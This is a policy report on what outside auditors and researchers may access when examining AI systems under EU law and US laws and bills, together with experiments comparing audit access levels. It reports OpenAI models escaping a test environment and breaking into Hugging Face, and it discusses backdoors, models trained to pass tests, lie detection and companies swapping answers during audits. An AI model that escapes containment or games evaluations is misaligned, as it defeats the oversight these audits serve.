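"Employee-level" access here means access to the model, but not to the staff who can explain it. For general-purpose models, the Commission can demand documents and information under Article 91, but Article 92 does not let it enter offices and question staff, a power the Omnibus created for AI systems. The AI Office supervises both the system and the model for a product such as ChatGPT, so it could probably combine the two sets of powers in that case.

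Even full access to a model would not reveal all of its developer's decisions. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* (Martino Lena, 2026) points out that developers decide what "safe" means, which results count as conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. An evaluator with the weights could repeat a company's tests and still not know why the company considered them sufficient. Martino Lena proposes a public classification of such choices, which would make them visible without telling companies how to decide.

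### How the Commission chooses experts

The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It normally publishes a call for applicants with selection criteria, and it can keep a list of qualified applicants. It can also appoint members of its scientific panel directly or hire experts under the EU's ordinary spending rules. An academic could therefore get nearly the same access as the developer's own employees, but only after the Commission decides which model to evaluate and why.

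When judging independence, the Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI provider. It also looks at earlier appointments and at contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests, remain independent throughout the appointment and have adequate security. A provider can raise concerns about an expert, and the Commission can end the appointment if changed circumstances cast serious doubt on the expert's independence.

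These criteria are looser than those in some other fields. Uuk notes in comments on the draft that the European Medicines Agency restricts experts who have worked in the pharmaceutical industry within the past three years. The draft did not mention research funding, free computing power or seats on advisory boards. The final version added declarations of interest and clearer grounds for removal, but it does not ban experts from taking a job with a provider after the evaluation.

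Stricter rules could leave the Commission short of experts, since many people who know how to test frontier models learned to do it at the companies that make them. Uuk therefore suggested placing no restrictions on past ties until August 2028, so that former employees and recent contractors could serve if they had no current ties, and tightening the rules afterwards. The final text leaves the Commission to weigh such ties case by case.

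### Has the Commission used these powers?

The Commission has asked companies for information, but there is no public sign that it has evaluated a model under Article 92. Its powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Companies whose models pose systemic risks received extra questions about their duties to assess and reduce those risks.

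The requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. They followed several incidents at AI companies that summer. In the most prominent, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

On 11 September, a Commission spokesman told AI companies to get their "house in order" and said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before. By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It could also be conducting an evaluation in private,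 because the implementing regulation's rules on evaluations do not require it to announce them or publish the findings.

The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, which left enforcement unclear in the Hugging Face break-in, according to a *New York Times* investigation reported by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Andrš (2026) reads the Act more broadly, arguing in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that it may cover models that a company never releases publicly. If the narrower reading prevails, the Commission could be unable to examine the unreleased models on which internal safety teams do much of their work.

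Staffing is another constraint. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 people just before the powers took effect. The *New York Times* put the AI safety unit at about 40 in September. The AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. Under the Omnibus, the office must have adequate resources, but the amount depends on the EU budget.

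The Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it finds initial evidence of a breach and an urgent risk of serious damage. Neither outside researchers nor most internal teams have this power.

### What the Code of Practice promises

Developers can show they meet their duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter applies to models with systemic risk and contains two promises to outside evaluators.

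Before releasing such a model, a company that has signed must have qualified independent evaluators test it, as well as its own staff. It can skip the independent testing if the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed a full assessment. It can also skip it if it searches early and finds no suitable evaluators, but it must then account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

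After release, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of its model on the market. The evaluators should also receive the version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, the model's written reasoning. The company must publish its criteria for choosing among applicants. It may not train its models on the evaluators' tests without permission.

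The Code also contains a safe harbour, under which companies promise not to take legal or technical action against these evaluators for their tests or for publishing the results. Evaluators must not, among other things, deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data or endanger public safety, and they must report vulnerabilities through the company's published procedure. The company can normally delay publication until no more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, but it can take longer in exceptional cases, such as when disclosure would materially increase the risk.

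For an academic, this is the closest the EU's AI rules come to an application procedure. But the company sets the criteria, chooses the evaluators and initially decides what access is "adequate". Researchers have since tried to define that word by proposing specific access levels. A rejected applicant has no regulator to appeal to, unlike a platform researcher whose request goes to a Digital Services Coordinator.

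The Commission's list of the code's signatories in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the promises to evaluators. Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign must still comply with the Act but can choose another way to do so. The Omnibus preamble says that such codes have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption that a signatory complies. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve a code through binding legislation.

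### What independent researchers can obtain

The AI Act gives independent researchers no right to apply for access. No article creates a status like that of a vetted researcher, and no authority decides researchers' requests. Uuk asked the Commission to let researchers and civil society groups submit evidence during enforcement proceedings, but the final implementing regulation did not provide for this. The right to be heard before the Commission closes a case extends to a company that builds on another's model and complains about its supplier, but not to a university that found the same fault.

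The Act allows member states to give workers more protection when employers use AI, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). National law could therefore let employees' representatives bring in an expert to examine a hiring tool.

Researchers can consult the EU's public database of high-risk systems without permission. A provider's entry gives the system's purpose, a short description of its data and logic, and usually the instructions for use. Public authorities that use such systems must register too and summarise their assessment of the effects on fundamental rights. Systems for policing and migration go into a section that the public can't see. The database will help researchers find systems to study, but it contains no datasets or test results. It is also unlikely to have many entries before the high-risk obligations begin.

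Some providers will decide that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk and is therefore exempt. They must still register it, but under the Omnibus the entry no longer includes a summary of the provider's reasons or the countries where the system is on sale. A researcher will be able to see which exemption the provider claims but not why the provider thinks it applies. Authorities can still ask for the full assessment.

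People affected by a high-risk system will have a right to an explanation of its role in certain decisions about them. Researchers could ask rejected job applicants to request these explanations and share them, although volunteers would not represent all applicants.

Anyone who finds evidence of a breach, including a researcher, can complain to a market surveillance authority. The AI Office has opened its own complaint and whistleblower tools. If a test with paired CVs showed that a hiring program scores women lower, the researcher could give the results to the market surveillance authority, which could then examine the training data. The researcher would have no right to see that data or take part in the examination.

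The scientific panel offers outside researchers more influence. Article 68 requires its members to have expertise in AI and to be independent of AI providers. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair. The panel can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, which may lead to an evaluation, and can ask the Commission to request information the panel needs. Membership does not entitle researchers to inspect a company's models for their own studies.

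Appointed experts have the deepest access but the least freedom to publish. Article 78 requires authorities to protect trade secrets, collect only the data they strictly need and delete it once they no longer need it, and the implementing regulation applies the same limits to experts. An expert who finds a serious flaw in a frontier model reports it to the Commission, but other scientists may never see the confidential evidence. Vetted researchers under the Digital Services Act see less but must publish their results.

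## What auditors may see under United States laws and bills

Congress has not given outsiders a general right to inspect AI systems, so states and cities have acted first. They have mostly borrowed from financial auditing, in which a company hires an outside organisation and lets it examine the company's records. For frontier models, the main examples are a law in Illinois and bills in Congress and California. New York City has an older law on hiring tools.

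### Illinois requires yearly audits from 2028

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a note by the law firm Skadden (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audits apply to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a frontier model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, each must publish and follow a framework for identifying and reducing catastrophic risks. The Act counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or other serious crime, or escaping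 human control.

From the same date, each company must hire a third-party auditor every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which replaced the bill's whole text in the Senate, gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act. The Senate adopted two later amendments before passing the bill, so the enacted clause may differ in detail. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) confirms that the version both houses passed still sets requirements for access.

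What is "reasonably necessary" depends on the auditor's task, which in Illinois is to determine whether the company complied. Suppose a company's framework promises to test every new frontier model for help with biological weapons before release. The auditor could ask for the test records, check their dates against the release date and see who signed them off. It would have a weaker case for running the tests again, and a still weaker one for demanding the model's weights. The clause covers "materials" and does not mention interviews with staff or use of the model. An auditor could argue that a compliance audit requires both, but the company could disagree.

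The company can also control how the auditor reads the material. To protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety, it may restrict note-taking and copying, forbid the auditor to keep or remove documents, and require the auditor to read them on its premises. The amendment does not require the company to choose the least restrictive measures that would work. An auditor who reads thousands of pages in a company office without taking notes would struggle to compare them with what an engineer says a week later, or to defend a disputed finding.

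In the EU, a Digital Services Coordinator can settle such disputes quickly for vetted researchers, but no one has that job here. The state's attorney general can sue for penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. But a lawsuit is a slow way to obtain a missing file, and by asking for one the auditor would be accusing its own client.

The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the rules, assess the company's internal controls and explain what kinds of information the auditor reviewed. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. Under the amendment, state officials can request the report, but it will also have the company's redactions. Outsiders will probably not see a report before 2028.

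### The FRONTIER Act would add continuing assessment

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require large developers to undergo a yearly outside compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. The largest would also have to hire an "independent verification organisation", licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess them continuously.

| | Illinois yearly audit | FRONTIER Act yearly audit | FRONTIER Act continuing assessment |
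|---|---|---|---|
| Size of company | Annual revenue above $500 million | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI |
| Main question | Did the company follow the rules and its own framework? | Did the company follow its own framework? | Are the framework and safeguards good enough? |
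| Access | Materials reasonably necessary | Materials, records, staff, systems and other information reasonably necessary | The same, on request |
| Security restrictions | May include limits on notes and copies, and on-site review | The same | Must be reasonable and narrowly tailored |
| Duty to report limits on access | None stated | None stated | Yes |
| Reports | Yearly | Yearly | At least every six months |

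The federal bill's yearly audit would improve on the Illinois clause by listing staff and systems among the things auditors may access. An auditor could, for example, ask an engineer why a test result never reached the executives who approved a release. In this respect, a private auditor in the United States would have more access than the European Commission has when it evaluates a model under the AI Act. However, the bill does not list weights or unreleased versions, and "systems" could mean anything from a document archive to the model itself.

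A company can pass either yearly audit by keeping modest promises. If its framework requires one day of testing and it tests for one day, the auditor has little to report. Continuing assessment addresses this weakness by checking whether the framework, governance and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines that as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verifier would therefore have to judge how useful a model is as well as how dangerous it is, and access to the developer's files will not be enough to judge its usefulness.

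An assessment would work as follows:

1. The verifier asks for the records, staff and systems it needs, and the company must provide them promptly.
2. The verifier sends its report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time.
3. The company has 14 days to explain how it will correct any problems.
4. The verifier has seven days to say whether those steps are adequate.
5. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the company sends the department its own account, including the verifier's opinion.

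If new information overturns an earlier finding, the verifier must report that within seven days. If the verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The Commerce Department could also order an extra assessment after a serious incident.

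The duty to report limits on access matters because a reader of an ordinary audit cannot tell whether a company has no problems or has kept the auditor from seeing them. A verifier would have to disclose, for example, that the company let it interview managers but not the engineers who ran the tests. It would also have a strong reason to do so, because the department must revoke a verifier's licence if models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the company failed to correct it adequately. Verifiers must also keep the materials supporting each report for at least five years, which would be hard to reconcile with a ban on taking copies.

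The assessments would cover a developer's internal use of frontier models as well as the models it releases. A licensed verifier with prompt access to staff and systems could take part in several of an internal team's tasks, including monitoring, investigating incidents and recommending changes. It would have no express right to alter a model or use the company's computing power. Whether it could do either would depend on how the department and the courts interpreted "access to systems".

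The bill has not become law. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors from both parties (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A month later, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was still pressing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing AI models (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). OpenAI endorsed parts of the bill on 15 September, the first time it had supported a federal requirement for outside assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

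That support did not produce a law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senate Republicans blocked attempts that month to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Any bill that has not passed when the next Congress begins on 3 January 2027 lapses, so supporters would have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act in a Congress where Democrats will control both chambers.

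A federal law could also displace state audits. Obernolte and colleagues drew the FRONTIER Act from a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. That draft would override, for three years, state and local laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Under the Illinois Senate amendment, a company could meet the state's requirements by following a federal law, but only if that law required audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's own.

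### California and Virginia are deciding who may audit

California nearly required audits before Illinois did. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models hire a third-party auditor each year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts to suggest another approach, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

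SB 53, the law that followed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but does not require them to hire an auditor. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes the law's logic as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while giving government bodies ways to verify the results. It concludes that California still needs to strengthen the supply of people and organisations able to do this verification.

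Two further California measures address that supply. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* lists both among laws enacted in 2026. The coalition campaigns for such laws and took part in the California hearings. By its account, SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards and procedures for verification organisations. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and bars unregistered people and companies from offering or conducting AI audits. As the coalition describes them, neither measure requires developers to open their files to auditors.

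The scope of the register could affect academics, who often call their own studies "audits". According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405*, an earlier version of the bill applied only to audits that a state statute requires an independent third party to perform, so a university team that tested a chatbot on its own initiative would not need to register. A ban on all unregistered audits, read literally, could cover that team.

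Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of independent AI auditors and recommend a bill, which legislators could consider in early 2027. HB 797 does not itself grant anyone access.

This preparatory work may still influence what auditors see. Laws that grant whatever is "reasonably necessary" depend on some agreement about what a competent audit involves, but little such agreement exists. The Center for Democracy and Technology's overview *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls effective assessment an open technical and policy challenge, because it is hard to design tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know. If California's standards stated that a proper assessment includes testing a model without its safeguards, auditors elsewhere could cite them when a company refused to allow it.

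### The Assure Act would put state-assigned evaluators inside companies

California legislators proposed a much stronger form of access on 7 December 2026. The ASSURE Act, or AB 1, would place state-assigned "embedded evaluators" inside large frontier developers. Companies would lose the power to choose their own examiners, which they keep under the Illinois law and the federal bill. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's summary of her bill, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), presents it as a response to the previous summer's incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. It was unclear whether SB 53 had required companies to report any of these incidents, so most of what the public knows came from voluntary disclosure.

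An embedded evaluator could notice things that a yearly auditor would have to reconstruct, such as a warning that an engineer raised in a meeting but nobody wrote down. The bill would also require developers to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, so the evaluator could be present during the assessment. How closely the evaluators' access would match an employee's depends on the bill's detailed clauses, which legislators can still change.

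AB 1 would make companies report serious incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. It would let the state's Office of Emergency Services issue orders to contain an incident or make a company disclose information about one. The bill would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*).

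The speaker of the California Assembly is a co-author of the bill and the state's attorney general is a sponsor, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that endorses the bill but expects corrections to its technical flaws. Several OpenAI employees have also praised it publicly. The bill may still fail, and Newsom, who signed SB 53, is about to leave office.

### Many leading models fall below the computing threshold

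The Illinois law, California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act all define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. New York State's law on frontier developers uses the same threshold and adds a minimum computing cost of $100 million. Legislators chose computing power because they could state it as a number and because, for years, models trained with more of it were usually more capable.

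That link has weakened. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of what AI could do, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He added that public estimates of the computing used to train Claude models had typically been too high.

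A company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or begun to train, at least one model above the threshold. Suppose a company with enough revenue releases three models in a year, one trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and two with 5 × 10²⁵. The first model brings the company under the Illinois law, but the company's framework and published risk assessments have to cover only that model. An auditor who asked for the other two models' safety tests would have to explain why those tests were necessary to check a framework that need not mention either model, even if one of the two was the most capable model on the market.

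A company can choose to include smaller models in its framework, and the auditor could then check whether it followed the framework for those models. A rival that trained only the two smaller models would not be audited.

The computing count may be disputed. Both the Illinois amendment and the federal bill include computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. A model that starts below the threshold could therefore cross it later. Neither expressly counts the computing used to train a larger model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one. Outsiders can't easily check a company's figures, as Kaplan's remark about public estimates suggests. The auditor has a right to see the training records only once the law applies to the company.

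AB 1 would lower California's threshold to 10²⁵ operations, according to Mowshowitz. This is the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks. All three models in the example would then count. The bill would also define a large developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, so it could cover a start-up with hardly any revenue.

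A lower threshold would help for a while. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and would fall below the new threshold soon afterwards. A definition based on performance, which Brundage and colleagues prefer, would avoid this problem, but somebody would have to run the tests and decide which ones count.

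The FRONTIER Act would make the threshold especially hard to correct. Commerce Department officials would have to review it at least every two years, taking account of gains in efficiency. Such gains are a reason to lower the threshold, since they let developers build dangerous models with less computing. But the officials could only raise it, so lowering it would require another act of Congress.

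### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, is the best-known American audit law for high-risk uses of AI. It applies to automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring or promotion, regardless of how much computing power went into them. An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

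The audit consists mostly of calculating "impact ratios". The auditor divides the share of each group that the tool selects by the share for the group with the highest share. If a tool advances 100 of 200 men and 40 of 200 women, the rates are 50 and 20 per cent, and the women's ratio is 0.4. The auditor repeats this for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Black women. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

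These calculations require records of past outcomes, or test data if there are too few records. They don't require the training data, source code or model, and the law gives the auditor no right to demand those. An auditor could therefore report that the tool favours men without finding out why. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so it doesn't stop an employer from publishing a poor result and continuing to use the tool, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

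In 2024 Wright, Muenster and colleagues reported in *Null Compliance* that 155 student investigators had checked the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from only 18 employers, fewer than 5 per cent, and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers may not have broken the law, because an employer may use no automated tool, or may decide that its tool only advises a human recruiter and so falls outside the law's definition. The investigators could not distinguish these cases from violations, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools and need not explain the decision.

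A later official review suggests that the city was missing violations too. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller's office reported that its auditors had reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied largely on complaints, but the city's helpline misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools. Rejected applicants also may not know that a tool scored them, which makes it hard for them to complain.

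The law's record is also relevant to frontier audits, because a duty to hire an auditor achieves little if companies decide for themselves whether it applies to them and nobody checks. Illinois and the federal bill would partly address this by requiring large developers to register with the government, but a company that thought its models fell below the threshold would not register.

### What these laws offer independent researchers

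None of these laws and bills lets a researcher, such as a sociologist studying how a developer handles safety warnings, apply for access. In Illinois and under the FRONTIER Act, the company chooses and pays the auditor or verifier who sees the records. Under AB 1, the state would assign an evaluator to see them.

Researchers will be able to read the published reports, except for what the company has redacted. Freedom-of-information requests are unlikely to get them the rest, because the Illinois amendment exempts unredacted audit reports and the auditor's working papers from disclosure, and the federal bill exempts verifiers' reports and supporting materials. The federal bill lets federal and state law officers challenge redactions in a verifier's report as too broad, but researchers would have to persuade one of them to do it.

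Researchers can also send evidence to the authorities. Under the Illinois amendment, any member of the public could report a serious safety incident. Officials must review reports from developers but "may" review those from the public.

The most promising route for outside researchers is through the federal bill's rules on subcontracting. A licensed verifier could hire an organisation with specialised expertise to do part of an assessment, and the rules do not exclude university laboratories. A group that studies deception in language models, for example, might examine a developer's unreleased model this way. It would have to meet the same rules on conflicts of interest and confidentiality as the verifier, and would work on the verifier's question instead of its own.

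## What each level of model access lets an auditor find

The laws and bills described so far give outsiders very different levels of access to a model. An expert working for the European Commission may examine the weights, an auditor in Illinois may see only documents, and most independent researchers can only send queries. How much these differences matter depends on what the auditor is looking for. Researchers have begun to measure their effect by running the same audit with different levels of access and comparing the results.

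### The 2024 case against black-box audits

When Casper and colleagues published their paper in January 2024, the known outside audits of leading models had mostly relied on black-box access, in which auditors can only query a model and see its outputs. While lobbying over the draft AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check a system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues called this claim unsubstantiated and argued that black-box access cannot support a rigorous audit.

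An auditor who can only query a model has to guess which inputs matter, because there are far more possible inputs than anyone could try. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer at random once in every 10,000 replies. An auditor who sends 400 queries has about a 4 per cent chance of seeing it, and would need about 30,000 queries for a 95 per cent chance. A backdoor, meaning a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, is even harder to find, because queries will reveal it only if one of them contains the trigger. The developer may also learn what the test questions are and train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

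White-box access also lets auditors calculate gradients, which show how a small change to an input would change the output, and use them to guide a search for harmful prompts. Some of these prompts look like gibberish, so a human tester would be unlikely to think of them. Auditors can also fine-tune the model to see whether abilities that safety training suppressed come back, and study the model's internal activity for signs of what it has learned.

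Casper and colleagues illustrate this last technique with an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. With queries alone, the auditor can collect conversations in which the chatbot doesn't pander, but it might still pander in the next one. With access to the internal activity, the auditor can train a classifier to use that activity to tell whether a user has revealed conservative or liberal views. If no classifier can do so, the chatbot probably isn't tracking the difference and so can't pander to it. That would be stronger evidence than the conversations, although the auditor might have used a weak classifier.

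The paper reports that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who had used gradients on open models and then tried the resulting prompts on the closed ones. This counts against its conclusion, because it means outsiders could get some of the benefits of white-box access without having it. The paper was also a review of techniques, so it could not measure how much more an auditor finds with each level of access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, published later that year, pointed out that black-box tests work on any kind of model, and left open when an auditor needs more access.

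### An experiment with three audit tasks

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) varied how much of a model the auditor could see, how many queries it could use, and how much computing power it had. The auditor was a probe, a small neural network they trained to carry out the audit, and they used its number of parameters to represent computing power.

At the lowest level of access, the probe used only the model's answer. The next level added the numerical score behind the answer or, for language models, a summary of the word probabilities. Further levels added the model's hidden layers, which are the steps of calculation between input and answer, starting with those nearest the answer.

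| | Fairness gap | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How far apart are the model's average decisions for two groups? | Did the developer return the model's real answer to this query? | Is this reply a lie? |
| Models | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each classifier | Between 100 and 3,000 transcripts for each language model |
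| Measure | Mean absolute error | AUROC | AUROC |

Mean absolute error is the average distance between the probe's estimate and the true value. If two models each have a true gap of 10 percentage points, and the probe estimates 13 for one and 8 for the other, the errors are 3 and 2 points, so the mean is 2.5 points.

AUROC measures how well a detector separates two kinds of case. For a lie detector, it is the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest reply. A detector that guesses at random scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

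### Fairness gaps: more queries help more than deeper access

For the fairness task, Goyal and colleagues trained each classifier on its own artificial data, pushing some towards large gaps and others towards small ones. More queries cut the probe's error by 4 to 10 percentage points, provided the probe was reasonably large. A larger probe cut it by 2 to 10 points, and showing the probe more of the model's internals cut it by only 1 to 3.

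A fairness gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the auditor needs only those outputs, and the main difficulty is collecting enough of them. The benefit of computing power may partly reflect the use of a trained probe, since subtracting one average from the other takes hardly any computing power.

A worked example shows how many queries such an audit takes. Suppose a CV-screening tool selects 50 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women. An auditor who doesn't know these rates tests a sample of applicants from each group. The 95 per cent margin of error on the gap is:

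margin = 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants tested in each group. The square root gives the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, and 1.96 standard errors on either side cover 95 per cent of a normal distribution. With 400 queries per group, the calculation is:

1.96 × √( 0.25/400 + 0.24/400 ) = 1.96 × 0.035 ≈ 0.069

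The margin is about 6.9 percentage points, so an auditor who measured a gap of 10 points could say only that the true gap was probably between 3 and 17. With only 100 queries per group, the margin would be 13.7 points, and the auditor could not rule out that the tool treats men and women equally. Cutting the margin to a fifth takes 25 times as many queries. With 10,000 queries per group, it falls to about 1.4 points, and the range narrows to between 8.6 and 11.4.

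The formula assumes that:

- the test applicants are a random sample of the people the tool will judge;
- each result is independent of the others;
- the tool stays the same throughout the test;
- the auditor gets the same answers an employer would get;
- there are enough results for the normal distribution to be a good approximation.

It also assumes different applicants in each group. An auditor who submits the same CV under a man's name and a woman's name needs a formula for paired results, which usually gives a smaller margin.

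Auditors can easily break the independence assumption. Suppose one saves time by writing 100 CVs per group and submitting four slightly reworded versions of each. The tool will tend to treat the four versions alike, so the 400 queries contain less information than 400 independent ones would. A standard correction divides the number of queries by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions and ρ is the correlation between their results. If ρ is 0.8, the 400 queries are equivalent to only about 118, and the margin grows from 6.9 to 12.6 points. Liu and Yang (2026) applied the same correction in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*. They audited 24 flawed medical models three times each, but the three audits of a model always agreed, so they counted the 72 audits as 24.

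Even with a precise measurement of the gap, an auditor could not tell why the tool favors men or whether the women it rejected would have done the job well. Answering those questions requires training data and records of outcomes.

### Finding faults with queries alone

Liu and Yang tested whether an auditor can find faults in a prediction model without seeing inside it. They used data from a trial of stroke patients to train eight models that predict death or disability. They then made 24 copies, each with one planted fault. Some copies underestimated the risk for a particular group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or time since the stroke. The auditor was an AI model, GPT-6 Astra, which could submit data for invented patients and see only the predicted risks.

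The AI found the planted fault in 69 of the 72 audits, typically in about 16 minutes. All three failures were on the model with the smallest reversed effect. A script Liu and Yang wrote for the purpose found all 24 faults, so the task did not require a very capable AI.

The auditor also raised many false or trivial alarms. Of the 1,089 reported problems that Liu and Yang could check, 60 per cent failed the test they had set in advance. Most of these were real but too small to pass, while 15 per cent of all the checkable reports described something they could not find in the model. The auditor reported at least one problem in 21 of its 24 audits of models with no planted fault. In models with a planted fault, it usually listed that fault first, and anyone with query access can check each report by sending more queries, so the false alarms take time to check but do not make the method useless.

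Three conditions made the task easier than many real audits. The instructions listed the three kinds of problem to look for, and most of the planted faults were large. The models also returned a numerical risk, while a hiring tool may return only "accept" or "reject", which reveals much less per query.

For two models, Liu and Yang also gave the auditor the weights, which barely improved its description of how the models worked. The description accounted for 95.1 per cent of the variation in the models' predictions with the weights and 94.7 per cent without them. Neither model had a planted fault, so the comparison does not show whether weights would help an auditor find one.

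### Catching a company that changes its answers

A black-box audit shows how a system behaves in practice only if the company gives the auditor the same answers as everyone else. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats this match with real behaviour as guaranteed and counts it as a strength of black-box audits. But *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) describes how a platform could switch to a more lenient content-moderation model during a fairness audit and switch back afterwards, which researchers call "fairwashing". The 2025 paper notes that platforms have already been found to behave differently during audits than in ordinary use.

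Goyal and colleagues tested whether deeper access would expose a similar trick. In their experiment, a dishonest developer answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different one. For example, a company might want to hide that its tool rejects a woman with a career break. When the auditor submits her CV, the company returns the result for a similar applicant whom the tool accepts. The researchers chose each substitute to be as close as possible to the real query while getting the opposite answer from the model with similar confidence.

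A probe that saw only the answers had an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than guessing, however many queries or parameters it had, because "accept" looks the same whichever applicant it belongs to. Adding the numerical score raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average. The hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06 and the layer nearest the input 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. Together, these gains bring the average to about 0.69, which is far from reliable. That average includes probes trained on a single query per model, which did little better than chance. More queries helped up to about 100 per model.

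A careless developer is much easier to catch. In another version of the test, the researchers substituted the nearest input with the opposite answer, regardless of its confidence. These substitutes tended to be borderline cases with scores near zero, and a probe with access to the score detected them almost every time.

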